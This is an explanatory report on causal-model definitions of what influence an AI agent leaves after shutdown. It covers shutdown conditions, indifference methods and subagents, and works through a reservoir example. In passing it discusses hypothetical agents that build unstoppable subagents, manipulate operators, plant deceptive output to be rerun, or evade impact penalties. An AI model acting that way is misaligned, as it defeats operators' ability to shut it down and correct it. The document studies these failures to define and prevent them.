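# Causal definitions of an AI agent's influence after it has been shut down

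## What is a causal model of an agent, and what can outlast its shutdown?

Shutting down an AI system means halting its computation, after which it takes in no more observations and issues no more commands. Its effects on the world can continue. Water it released keeps flowing downhill, a program it installed on another machine keeps running, and people it persuaded of something may believe it for years. Residual influence here means any effect an agent has on the world after its own computation has halted.

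Researchers have written a lot about how to get an AI system to accept shutdown, but relatively little about what remains afterwards. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) comes close by defining the shutdown event to cover the system and any subagents, meaning programs or agents that the original agent created or set to work. Few published works define residual influence directly. Several of the definitions in later sections come from research on other problems, such as side effects or the manipulation of users, and their extension to shutdown is this report's own.

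What these definitions share is a way of writing down causes, the structural causal model.

### Variables, functions and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each a function of its direct causes and an independent random input. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework in the mid-1990s by combining structural equations from economics and social science, potential outcomes from statistics, and graphs from probabilistic reasoning (Pearl 2009, *Causal inference in statistics*). The geneticist Sewall Wright had already combined equations with graphs in the 1920s.

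*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition of a causal model with four parts: the variables the modeller cares about, a random input for each variable, a function for each variable, and a probability distribution over the random inputs. The random inputs stand for everything the model leaves out. The functions must not form a loop, so no variable is among its own causes. Once the random inputs have values, applying the functions in order gives every other variable a value, so the distribution over the inputs also determines a distribution over the other variables.

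The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas supply is on. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the flame level determines how well done the meat on the grill is. If the gas is on, the igniter is pressed and the knob is at 3 (high), the flame is also at 3 and the meat comes out well done. The model's graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the function for the second, so arrows run from the knob to the gas level, from the gas level to the flame, and from the flame to the meat.

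An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable to a value by replacing its function and leaves all other functions unchanged. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it to hold the flame at 1. This replaces the flame's function with the constant 1. The meat's function still applies, so the meat now comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3 because changes travel only forwards along the arrows. In the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow pointing into the flame.

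*Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves that replacing functions is equivalent to deleting arrows, provided that the arrows were derived from the functions. If a modeller supplies a graph with an extra arrow that corresponds to no dependence in the functions, the equivalence holds only when that arrow points into a variable under intervention. So the functions contain the causal content, and the graph is a summary of them.

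Setting a variable differs from observing it. Someone who sees a low flame can infer that the knob is probably low, but someone who forces the flame low with kerosene learns nothing about the knob. Pearl's general point is that a probability distribution contains no information about how it would change under new conditions. For example, the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases doesn't show whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Answering that requires causal assumptions, which nobody can verify without experiments. *Causal Inference*, a recent review (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), starts from the same requirement. Without such assumptions, even a complete log of what a halted AI did and what happened later does not establish what the system caused.

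One of the assumptions is modularity. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) illustrates it with a garden hose: turning on the hose wets the ground but doesn't change how rain wets the ground. Most physical mechanisms are modular in this way. A process that recomputes its behaviour whenever its surroundings change is not, because changing one function (how the surroundings respond) changes another (what the process does). This exception will matter a great deal for programs that an AI leaves running.

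One old complaint about interventions is that they do not always have a definite meaning. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) recounts it from David Heckerman and Ross Shachter, who asked in 1995 what it would mean to intervene on someone's sex. They wanted models to contain explicit decisions for whatever someone could do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes interventions definite by assuming a specified procedure for measuring and setting every variable in the model. In the case of shutdown, the complaint applies to some interventions more than others. Closing a valve or killing a process is a definite act, but nobody knows how to set a person's opinion back to what it would have been without the AI. Anyone who uses a model containing do(opinion = original) therefore needs to explain what that intervention stands for.

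Counterfactual values describe what would have happened in a particular case that has already occurred, whereas interventions describe what would happen in general. Pearl writes Y_x(u) for the value that the outcome Y would take in the individual case u, had X been x. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes how to compute this value when u is unknown. The first step is to infer the random inputs that must have produced what happened, or their probabilities if several could have produced it. The next is to make the intervention and recompute the outcome with the same inputs, so that any difference in the outcome is due to the intervention.

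### Decisions and policies

Nothing so far distinguishes an agent from a grill. Causal influence diagrams add the distinction. They are causal graphs whose nodes the modeller marks as chance events, an agent's decisions, or the utilities it pursues. They remain in current use: *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for instance, states its problem in them. Everitt and colleagues draw one for a system that recommends content:

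```
posts (D) ─────────► opinion (O)
    │                     │
    └────► clicks (U) ◄───┘
```

D is the agent's decision whether to show the user political or apolitical posts. O, the user's opinion, is a chance node that depends on the posts and a random input. U, the utility, is the number of clicks, which depends on the posts and the user's opinion. An arrow into a decision node would mean that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides, but this graph has no such arrows.

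The model behind the diagram has functions for O and U but none for D. Everitt and colleagues call this a structural causal influence model, and it differs from an ordinary structural causal model only in that missing function. A policy, the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into decisions, supplies it. Formally, a policy is a function from the decision's observed causes, together with a random input in case the agent randomises, to a decision. Every other function in the model has the same form, so adding a policy produces an ordinary causal model, and the definitions of intervention and counterfactual value apply unchanged. Carey and Everitt do the same for an agent with several decisions, where a policy consists of one rule for each. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) states that, for a single decision, the policy and the values of the random inputs determine the value of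 every variable.

Any policy turns the diagram into a causal model, not only an optimal one (one that maximises expected utility). This is useful for questions about shutdown because they concern the system that was actually running, which may have had a foolish or broken policy.

With the policy in place, a modeller can vary the agent's contribution at two levels. The intervention do(D = apolitical) changes one decision and keeps the policy for any others. What Everitt and colleagues call a soft intervention replaces one function with another, so it can change the whole policy. The alternative action or policy can serve as a baseline against which an effect is measured. Kenton and colleagues add that the timing of an intervention matters. Agents may choose different policies in response to an intervention if it comes before they choose and they learn of it, but not if it comes afterwards.

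A causal graph doesn't itself represent time, though, and shutdown happens at a particular time. Modelers usually handle this by giving each quantity a separate node for each moment. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for an agent acting over many steps, with nodes for the state, action and reward at every step. In such a model, residual influence is represented by paths of arrows from decisions before shutdown to variables after it, perhaps through many intermediate nodes. The recommender already has such a path. If its operators switch it off an hour after it has shown the posts, the user's opinion has already formed, and whatever the user then does because of that opinion is downstream of D.

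### How far the world has moved, or what moved it

An older way to assess an AI's effect on the world, used in work on impact measures, is to compare the world as it is with the world as it would otherwise have been. An impact measure is a penalty on an AI's objective that grows with the change the AI makes. The hope is that a system with a small enough impact is safe even if its goal is badly chosen. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, break any such measure into a default world, a way of measuring the difference from it, and a model for predicting both.

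In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare the world with the AI on to a default world in which it was never turned on. They propose describing each world by millions, if not billions, of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They don't compare the worlds atom by atom because every act rearranges atoms and the rearrangements multiply. One version of their penalty is the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of the variables' values.

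Armstrong and Levinstein make this comparison with ordinary conditional probability, so it is not strictly causal, and they note that one might prefer counterfactuals. Their set-up brings it closer to a causal comparison, because the signal that starts the AI has to cross an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If the gas has no other connection with the rest of the world, the blockage works like the coin flip in a randomised trial, and observing that the AI stayed off gives the same probabilities as keeping it off would.

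*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline state, and the agent's behavior depends heavily on which baseline is used. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. In the paper's test environment, it takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the baseline is the state that would exist had the agent done nothing since the start, the agent has an incentive to undo its own good work. It earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt, then puts the vase back to break, because the vase broke in the baseline.

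Their remedy is a baseline in which the agent skips only its latest action, but on its own this baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still whole, so the current state hardly differs from the baseline. By the time the vase breaks, the newer baselines also have it on the belt, so the breakage never shows up as a difference. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both states forward with the agent doing nothing and compare what happens along the way. Their do-nothing action by definition has the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step, so the forward run from the current state is in effect a forecast of what a shutdown now would leave behind. They did not design it for that purpose, but it is about as close as this literature gets to residual influence.

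They compare the two runs using relative reachability, which measures how much harder it is for the agent to reach each possible state than it would be from the baseline, averaged over all states. A related measure, attainable utility preservation, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on, counts changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Both measures depend on what the agent itself could bring about. Naiff and Goel report that an agent penalized for gains in its own ability can therefore escape the penalty by building a subagent, whose actions do not count as its own. Shutdown is the extreme case, because the agent can no longer bring about anything while the subagent keeps acting.

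Comparing states and tracing causes overlap, since the forward runs are themselves counterfactuals and computing them requires a causal model of the environment. But comparing states produces only a distance between two world states. That number does not show which decision changed which variable, or by which route, and two very different histories can produce the same number. Farquhar and colleagues similarly contrast their method, which trains an agent only on effects that travel along chosen paths, with methods that discourage changes to part of the environment whatever the reason for them.

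### The reservoir

A small example, this reference's own, makes the difference exact, and later sections return to it. An AI manages a reservoir, and its operators halt it. Afterwards it rains. The rain W adds 0 or 2 to the water level with equal chance. The level, measured from a reference mark, is

Y = W + R + V,

where R is water already on its way when the AI halts and V is the valve's contribution. The AI may have left things in any of five conditions.

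| What the AI left | R | V | Y if W = 0 | Y if W = 2 | Mean of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A surge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A timer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A fixed controller | 0 | 2 − W | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A planner | 0 | 2 − W | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The surge is water in a channel, with no device running. The timer is a device, but it opens the valve by the same amount in any weather. The fixed controller measures the rain and makes up any shortfall below a level of 2. The planner does the same, but if the valve's effect changes, say because silt halves what each turn delivers, the planner works out a new rule while the controller keeps using the old one. The table cannot show this difference.

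If the AI leaves nothing behind, the mean level is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. With the surge or the timer, it is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and with the controller or the planner, it is (2 + 2)/2 = 2. What the AI leaves behind therefore raises the mean level by 1 in all four cases, and someone who knew only the means would report the same residual influence for each.

A finer comparison of states does not necessarily help. Armstrong and Levinstein's largest-gap penalty, for example, is one half in all four cases if the level is the only coarse variable and the first row of the table is the world in which the AI was never on. In that world, the level is 0 or 2, each with probability one half. Under the surge and the timer, the level is never 0, so the gap at 0 is one half, and no other gap is larger. Under the controller and the planner, the level is always 2, so the gaps at 0 and 2 are both one half.

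Using a single variable is a little unfair to Armstrong and Levinstein, who wanted billions. Adding the valve to the description would distinguish the surge from the timer, and the spread of the level already distinguishes the timer from the controller. The planner and the controller are harder to distinguish, because they produce the same valve settings and the same levels in all weather as long as the valve keeps working as it does now. A description detailed enough to include their software would show a difference between them, but nothing would mark it as more important than any other difference between states.

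Counterfactual values show more of the structure. If the AI left a surge and the gauge reads 3, the rain must have been 2, so the level would have been 2 without the surge. If it left the fixed controller and the gauge reads 2, the reading gives no information about which amount of rain fell, because the controller compensates for the rain. Both amounts remain equally likely, so without the valve the level would have been 0 or 2 with equal probability.

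The surge is a clear example of an effect in motion, one that unfolds after shutdown without any process adjusting it towards an outcome. The planner looks like a steered effect, which some process does adjust towards an outcome. The fixed controller is harder to classify. It holds the level at 2 despite the weather, which sounds like steering. But it is like a thermostat, and Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat on its own is an agent, because it would keep following its old rule even if the heater began to cool the room.

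The rest of this reference examines which of the four effects are steered, and whether the answer changes when the model uses different variables. The choice of variables can matter even in a model this small. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which other variables the model includes. A modeller who recorded only the total water added, R + V, would get 1 for both the surge and the timer, and could not tell that one of them involves a machine that somebody could still switch off.

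## How do existing causal models represent shutdown?

Carey and Everitt give the fullest causal model of shutdown so far, which they call a shutdown problem. It is a causal influence diagram for one agent that makes two decisions, and it must contain a path through these five nodes:

```
D₁ - - ► H - - ► D₂ - - ► S - - ► U
```

The example is a chatbot whose developers trained it to keep people talking for as long as possible. D₁ is the chatbot's first decision, such as whether to manipulate the user. H is the user's request, and H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is the second decision, in which the chatbot either complies or does something else, such as opening a new window to carry on the conversation. S is the shutdown event, with S = 0 if the system has shut down. U is the user's utility, a number for how well things turn out for the user, and the chatbot may be pursuing something different.

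The arrows are dashed because there can be other variables between the ones they connect. A shutdown problem can also contain further arrows, such as one from D₁ to U that bypasses S. If the chatbot told a lie at D₁, the lie can keep hurting the person through that path after S = 0, so this path would represent residual influence in the model. Carey and Everitt don't define a quantity for this influence.

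The model has only two decisions, but an agent may act thousands of times. Carey and Everitt treat the model as a snapshot, in which D₂ is the decision at the current step and D₁ stands for all earlier decisions.

### Why obeying and shutting down are separate nodes

An agent can decide to shut down but fail to do so. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent created subagents at D₁ that refuse to stop, so S stays at 1 whatever the agent chooses at D₂. A human can also pull the plug on a robot that chose to disobey, which sets S to 0. A model with a single node for "the agent obeys" could not represent either case.

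S also covers any subagents, so an agent has not shut down in their sense if its own process has halted but its helper programs are still running. The requirement goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. One of the paper's criteria is that programmers must remain able to shut the system down even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself, so it should create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

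Carey and Everitt build this requirement into the meaning of S = 0, but they do not define "subagent", so whoever writes the function for S has to decide what counts as one.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

They then state three conditions. U_{S=0} is the value U would take under do(S=0), and all probabilities and expectations assume the agent's actual policy.

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
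- Vigilance: if E[U | what the human observes] < E[U_{S=0} | what the human observes], then H = 0.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Obedience means that a request to shut down always leads to shutdown. Because the formula contains do(H = 0), it also covers requests that the human would never make. An agent that persuades its user never to ask is therefore obedient only if it would have shut down had the user asked.

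A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. They may also ask when it wouldn't be, so someone who always asks is vigilant. Caution is needed because the other two conditions allow an agent to make itself indispensable. If stopping it would be a disaster, even a vigilant human has no reason to ask. An agent is cautious if people's expected utility after stopping it would be at least 0, where 0 is the level they regard as neutral.

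Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is beneficial, meaning E[U] ≥ 0, if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop and the obedient agent does, so the utility is U_{S=0}. Otherwise, the expected utility is at least as high as it would be if the agent stopped. Averaging over all situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and the right-hand side is at least 0 because the agent is cautious.

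The result depends almost entirely on its conditions. Carey and Everitt admit that requiring vigilance with probability one is strict. They also concede that anyone who had the human's true utility function, which vigilance and caution both refer to, could simply build an agent to maximise it. The proof also relies on S = 0 representing the intended shutdown. If the modeller left a still-running subagent out of S, the agent can pass the test for obedience while the actual outcome is worse than the U_{S=0} in the calculation.

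### What caution leaves out

Caution is the condition most relevant to what happens after a shutdown, because it sets a minimum for the expected value of everything that follows. However, it does not attribute any of that value to the agent. This reference's own application of caution to the reservoir example shows how much harm and steering can differ.

Suppose the people downstream get a utility of 1 if the water level is at most 2, and −3 if it reaches 3 and floods them. The surge produces a level of 1 or 3 with equal chance, so the expected utility is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, and the AI that left the surge fails the caution condition. The planner holds the level at 2 in all weather, so the expected utility is 1, and the AI that left the planner passes. Caution therefore rejects the clearest effect in motion and accepts the clearest candidate for a steered effect. That is reasonable for a condition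 about harm, but it doesn't show whether the AI's influence has ended.

The timer is a worse case because the result depends on whether we call it a subagent. If it is not a subagent, it keeps running under do(S=0), the level is 1 or 3, and the AI fails with −1. If it is a subagent, do(S=0) stops it, so the valve adds nothing, the level is 0 or 2, and the AI passes with 1. Here do(S=0) is one of those interventions without a definite meaning, at least until somebody lists the subagents. The calculation for caution also assumes that a subagent has halted even if no one could in fact halt it. That failure to halt counts only against obedience.

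Caution also depends on events that have nothing to do with the agent. If the rain is 1 or 3 instead, an AI that left nothing behind fails the condition, with an expected utility of −1. A modeller could fix this by moving the neutral level to whatever the people downstream would have had without the AI, which Carey and Everitt's definitions permit. But the modeller would then have to choose a baseline, which was also a problem for the impact measures. And because caution is an expectation, large benefits can offset lasting harms. Carey and Everitt make a similar point about manipulation. An agent that satisfies all three conditions could still change a person's mood or preferences if it did enough good at the same time. Those changes could last after the agent is shut down.

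Soares and colleagues noted that defining shutdown matters, but Carey and Everitt write that the question has had only limited attention since, citing a single paper from 2016. Pulling the plug is enough for a simple system, but it may be dangerous if a system runs an electricity network, and it may achieve little if a system has outsourced its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt write that a shutdown agent should ideally "cease its influence on the world" and responsibly return control to the user.

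The first half of that ideal can't be met literally, because shutting down an agent doesn't bring back water that is already in the channel. The two halves also conflict. If a network controller spends its last minute balancing the load so that engineers can take over, it is exerting influence meant to last after its shutdown, and people would want it to do so. The ideal needs a narrower definition of influence than "any effect", and the shutdown problem doesn't include one.

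### Models in which nothing happens after shutdown

Other formal work avoids the issue by modelling shutdown as an absorbing state, which the process never leaves. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from a Markov decision process, a step-by-step model of states, actions and rewards, in which the agent sees the state only partly. One action, OFF, leads from any state to a single absorbing null state, where the reward is always 0.

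Such a model cannot represent residual influence. If the reservoir's AI chooses OFF, then surge, timer, controller and planner all lead to the same null state, which includes neither water nor weather. Their differences disappear because of how the modeller chose to represent shutdown. That choice suits Nayebi's purpose of studying whether an agent has reason to resist or seek its off switch. For that, it is enough to know what the agent loses by being off.

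Nayebi's later model, a game over many steps, is a little richer. The state includes a list of all active subagents, and the spawn action adds to it. After shutdown, each remaining step yields a utility that can depend on the state in which the shutdown happened, so the model can represent an agent that stopped too late. But the state is frozen after shutdown, so in the reservoir example the surge would stay in the channel forever and the rain would never fall. Nayebi requires every subagent to be corrigible, a condition he calls corrigible progeny, but the game has no step after shutdown at which a leftover subagent could act.

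Work that compares histories by their length makes a similar simplification. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter histories. In the paper's notation, the length of a history is the length of the world. That is harmless in a grid where the only things of value are coins that the agent itself collects, but it would be a strange assumption about a reservoir, which still exists after the agent is shut down.

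### Does the agent have a reason to leave subagents behind?

Whether an agent builds subagents that outlive it depends partly on its objective. Utility indifference, a method that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, gives the agent a normal objective R^N for when no one asks it to shut down and a shutdown objective R^S for when someone does. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the hope behind this method, which is that an agent that wants to behave well after the shutdown button is pressed will keep its shutdown code and pass that behaviour on to any subagents or successors.

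With only these two objectives, though, the agent may also care whether the button gets pressed. Utility indifference removes that incentive by adding a compensating reward f whenever the human asks for shutdown:

f = E[R^N | H = 1] − E[R^S | H = 0].

The compensation defeats part of the original aim, because it leaves the agent no reason to prepare for a shutdown request. If the human makes a request, the agent expects E[R^S | H = 0] + f, which equals the E[R^N | H = 1] it expects if the human makes none. So at D₁ the agent maximises E[R^N | H = 1], as if no request could come.

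Suppose, for example, that an unstoppable subagent would add 1 to the normal objective, and that R^S subtracts 100 if anything is still running after a request. Building the subagent raises E[R^N | H = 1] by 1 and lowers E[R^S | H = 0] by 100, so f rises by 101. This more than cancels the penalty, so the agent is 1 better off whether or not the request comes, and it builds the subagent. Carey and Everitt's theorem about utility indifference therefore has to assume that the agent can still obey at D₂ whatever it did at D₁.

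Causal indifference drops the compensation and maximises

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)].

The agent plans for both requests, but treats each as an intervention that its own behaviour cannot make more or less likely. Carey and Everitt class this as a path-specific objective because it ignores the path from D₁ to H. In the example, building the subagent now changes the total by 1 − 100 = −99, so the agent doesn't build it. Their theorem for this objective still assumes that the resulting agent is cautious and ensures vigilance, but for obedience it assumes only that some obedient policy exists. With a large enough penalty, the agent will find one.

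Neither method deals with people whom the agent has misled. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which the agent benefits from manipulating the operator, and agents using either method do so. The human's expected utility is −1/4 under utility indifference, and causal indifference selects the same policy. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, attributes other failures to the intervention itself, because an agent that plans around a button press with no ordinary cause has odd beliefs about how the press relates to the humans' intentions.

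### What counts as a subagent

Causal indifference stops an agent from building unstoppable subagents only if the penalty applies to the right things, which is the same problem that arose with the timer. Armstrong argues in *The subagent problem is really hard* that once an AI has created subagents to carry out its task, switching off the original achieves little. Even an AI that wants to shut itself down has no reason to want the same for its subagents.

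He then asks whether a corporation, an employee, or a human whom the AI has seduced is a subagent. A thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages might be one. A pile of rocks with water running through it might be an artwork or a slow computer.

The best definition he has found is that subagents are reactive intelligences that can plan. When a subagent is present, events that would otherwise have large effects, such as a meteor heading for Earth, have little effect because the subagent intervenes. He rejects this definition as a basis for control because an AI could program its subagents to avoid reacting in whatever way the definition specified. The objection is strong if the definition is a rule that a clever AI must obey, but weaker if it is used to examine what an AI left behind after shutdown. An AI that expected the examination could still prepare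 for it.

Armstrong's fallback is to limit the AI's total influence, so that subagents can exist but have little effect. He isn't confident in this either, because the remaining subagents could exploit any flaw in the definition of influence.

A decade later, the definition is still missing. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) constructs goals that accept updates, including shutdown, and extends the construction to the agents that an agent creates. The extension penalises every action that creates an agent that is not recursively corrigible, and assumes the designer already knows which actions these are. Hudson leaves a full definition of which actions create agents out of scope, and suggests that in the short term designers could approximate the penalised set with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This approximation would miss the reservoir's planner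 if the AI had written it as ordinary code.

Even a perfect definition would not provide a general test. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, so if a halted AI left a program running, operators could hope to check the program's next month more easily than its entire future.

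### Agents that act in order to be shut down

The models so far mostly deal with an agent that wants to stay on. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) examines the opposite design, in which an AI's primary goal is to be turned off and useful work is its second choice. The idea is that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous could also reach its own off switch, and would use it.

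Conitzer lists several ways this could go wrong, all of which are residual influences. The AI might blow up the world to make sure it is off. It might first release other powerful AI systems to check that its shutdown has succeeded. It might delay shutting down while it makes major changes to the world so that its plan cannot fail. It might even help similar AIs to shut down, reasoning that they would then do the same for it.

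Carey and Everitt's conditions apply differently to each of these cases. Blowing up the world satisfies S = 0 but violates caution. The released AI systems violate obedience if they count as subagents. A world rearranged during the delay may contain no subagent, so S = 0 holds. If the changes also do no net harm, the agent is cautious too, and the three conditions would not reveal that the AI had shaped what came next.

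Conitzer also considers an AI in a sealed sandbox whose work people inspect only after switching it off. The work might be designed to trick them into running the AI again outside the sandbox. A document like this is not a subagent by most standards, and it does nothing until someone reads it. Conitzer proposes asking for a shutdown that is quick and graceful and has little influence on the world, but acknowledges that this is hard to specify precisely.

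### What recent restatements keep

Some recent work has narrowed the shutdown problem. Thorstad quotes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2024 formulation, which requires agents to shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thorstad's own version replaces the button with a request and limits the problem to specified circumstances. He explicitly sets aside Soares and colleagues' clause about preserving shutdown as the system evolves. In both versions, an agent that stops on request but leaves a planner running satisfies the shutdown requirement. Nayebi and Hudson keep the clause about subagents, but Hudson also notes that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can ask it to stop.

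Work on deployed systems, by contrast, addresses effects that continue after shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the risk that operators terminate a supervisor agent while the sub-agents it launched keep running unseen, and recommends that the stop signal also reach the sub-agents. Retired AI systems can still affect behaviour, decisions and trust even when no program is running, so *AI Debris* (2026) proposes treating decommissioning as a stage of governance and measuring its effects.

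Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the most exact account of a finished shutdown, without defining a subagent. They ask what can still act on the authority given to the agent. Something may still be able to after the agent's process stops, because a message may already be in a queue or another program may hold credentials that the agent passed on. Their protocol retires the authority and then places a barrier at every service where an action could take effect. In their tests, an already scheduled effect got through when they only cancelled the task, and also when they retired the authority without the barriers. Retiring the authority and using the barriers blocked it. If evidence from any service is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer does not turn it into a success.

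Zhu and Wang's certificate covers future actions at registered services. It doesn't guarantee that past actions will be undone or that physical consequences will stop. Suppose the reservoir's valve checks credentials, and the timer, the controller and the planner all use the halted AI's credentials. The barrier then blocks all three, and only the surge remains. This would be useful for the operators to know, but it puts the timer, which ignores the weather, in the same class as the planner. Zhu and Wang also let work continue if someone else has independently authorized it. If the operators like the planner and give it its own credentials, the certificate can still be issued while the planner keeps aiming for the level that the halted AI chose.

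## Has influence ended when later events no longer depend on the agent's decisions?

A certificate of revoked authority covers what programs may still do, but not what happens to the water. A simpler definition covers both. It uses the total effect, which is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome through all causal paths together. An agent's influence has ended, on this definition, once replacing its decisions would change nothing from then on. In Pearl's notation, the condition is

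Y_π(u) = Y_0(u) for every later outcome Y and every individual case u,

where π is the policy the agent actually followed and 0 stands for a baseline of doing nothing. The same comparison underlies most impact measures, but applying it to shutdown, along with the reservoir calculations below, is this reference's own.

The condition doesn't specify which of the agent's decisions to replace. There are two obvious choices, and neither works.

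### All the decisions, or only those after the halt

Replacing all of the agent's actions with inaction gives what Naiff and Goel call the initial inaction baseline, a world in which the agent never acted. In the reservoir example, the water level in that world is the rain, W. The surge and the timer each change the level by (W + 1) − W = 1 in any weather. The controller and the planner each change it by 2 − W, which is 2 in dry weather and 0 in wet weather.

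By this test, influence never ends in a detailed enough model. In the model so far, only the AI that left nothing behind has no effect. That looks sensible, but the model covers only one measurement on one day. If half of the remaining surge drains away each day, the level after t days still differs by 1/2^t, which gets smaller but never reaches zero. Even the AI that left nothing in the channel used electricity, warmed a server room and sent the operators messages, so a model with more variables would show later differences for it too.

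Replacing only the decisions after the halt has the opposite result. A halted agent makes no decisions, so every later decision node already has the value "nothing". The intervention replaces each node's function with the constant it was already producing, so no other variable changes. With the surge and a rainfall of 2, the level is 3 with or without the intervention. With the planner it is 2 either way, because the valve setting is the planner's output, not the halted AI's decision. The difference is 0 in all five rows of the table, so by this test influence always ends at once. Naiff and Goel call this the future inaction baseline. It makes sense for an agent that is still choosing what to do next, but for a halted agent the two cases it compares are identical.

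One compromise is to replace only the decisions made in a window before the halt, such as the last day, but the answer then depends on the window's length. If the AI installed the planner a month ago and released the surge an hour ago, a one-day window includes the surge but not the planner, which is the reverse of what someone looking for steered effects would want.

A zero total effect doesn't guarantee that influence has ended. Suppose the AI released the surge and also left a pump that removes the extra water as it arrives. The level is W + 1 − 1 = W, the same as if the AI had never existed, but the AI's pump is keeping it there. Arbital's *Low impact*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes more drastic cases, in which an AI that is still running has been told to keep its impact small. The AI might cure cancer and then keep the world's death rate constant by other means, or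 edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done without it.

The condition also has to hold in each individual case, not just on average. Suppose dry and wet weather are equally likely, and a device adds 2 to the reservoir in dry weather and drains 2 from it in wet weather. The level would have been 0 when dry and 2 when wet, but the device makes it 2 when dry and 0 when wet. The device changes the level every time, yet the distribution stays the same because each level still has probability one half.

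Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, make the same point with an example in which a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want an agent that doesn't interfere when the person would break the vase, and doesn't break it itself in the other 90% of cases. The agent therefore has to compare its effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average over occasions. A simulation can do this by reusing the same random seed, but they don't know how to do it outside simulations.

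### Can some of the differences be ignored?

Yudkowsky argues that counting the variables an act affects doesn't work as a measure of impact, partly because every act slightly affects everything in its future. When you twitch your thumb, the gravitational ripples eventually exert infinitesimal forces on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Every act then has the maximum impact, so a penalty on impact no longer favours any act over another. An AI with a crude model of the world might discover this only once its model improved. By this measure, all AIs that have been shut down have the same residual influence, whether they left behind a planner or nothing.

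The other reason is chaos. A modeller could measure how far the variables move instead of counting them, but in a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow into large ones. If a difference doubles every day, one that starts at a millionth exceeds 1 after 20 days. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that has already disturbed the weather as much as possible receives no extra penalty for causing a hurricane on purpose. At the reservoir, spray from the valve would eventually change which days it rains on. W would then depend on the AI, and the surge's contribution of 1 would be lost among unintended differences of 2.

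The simplest repair is to ignore any difference below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the influence of the surge ends after seven days, because 1/2^7 is about 0.008. This works where disturbances die out, but only postpones the problem where they grow. A threshold also ignores small effects that add up. If a thousand leftover programs each raise the water by 0.005, each effect is below the threshold, but together they raise it by 5. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge a similar problem with a series of AIs that each have a low impact. The size of a difference is also a poor guide to whether steering continues. If the AI set off a landslide, the valley would have a different shape for centuries without any process adjusting it.

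Armstrong and Levinstein deal with chaos by counting only effects that someone could predict in advance. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of that, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that vote. The breakfast had a large effect, but they argue that it shouldn't count as a high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election. They therefore compare probabilities instead of actual outcomes. This excludes the chaotic effects on the weather, because a forecaster would give the same chance of rain three weeks from now in both cases. The surge still counts because its effect on the level is easy to predict.

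Yudkowsky suspects that this confuses the world with someone's knowledge of it, and asks whether an AI may release poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt. The number of victims can be predictable even when their names are not, which weakens the objection. But whether influence has ended then depends on who makes the forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein have the AI make them, which it can't do once it is halted. If the operators make them instead, an AI that planned further ahead than they can would seem to have no influence left.

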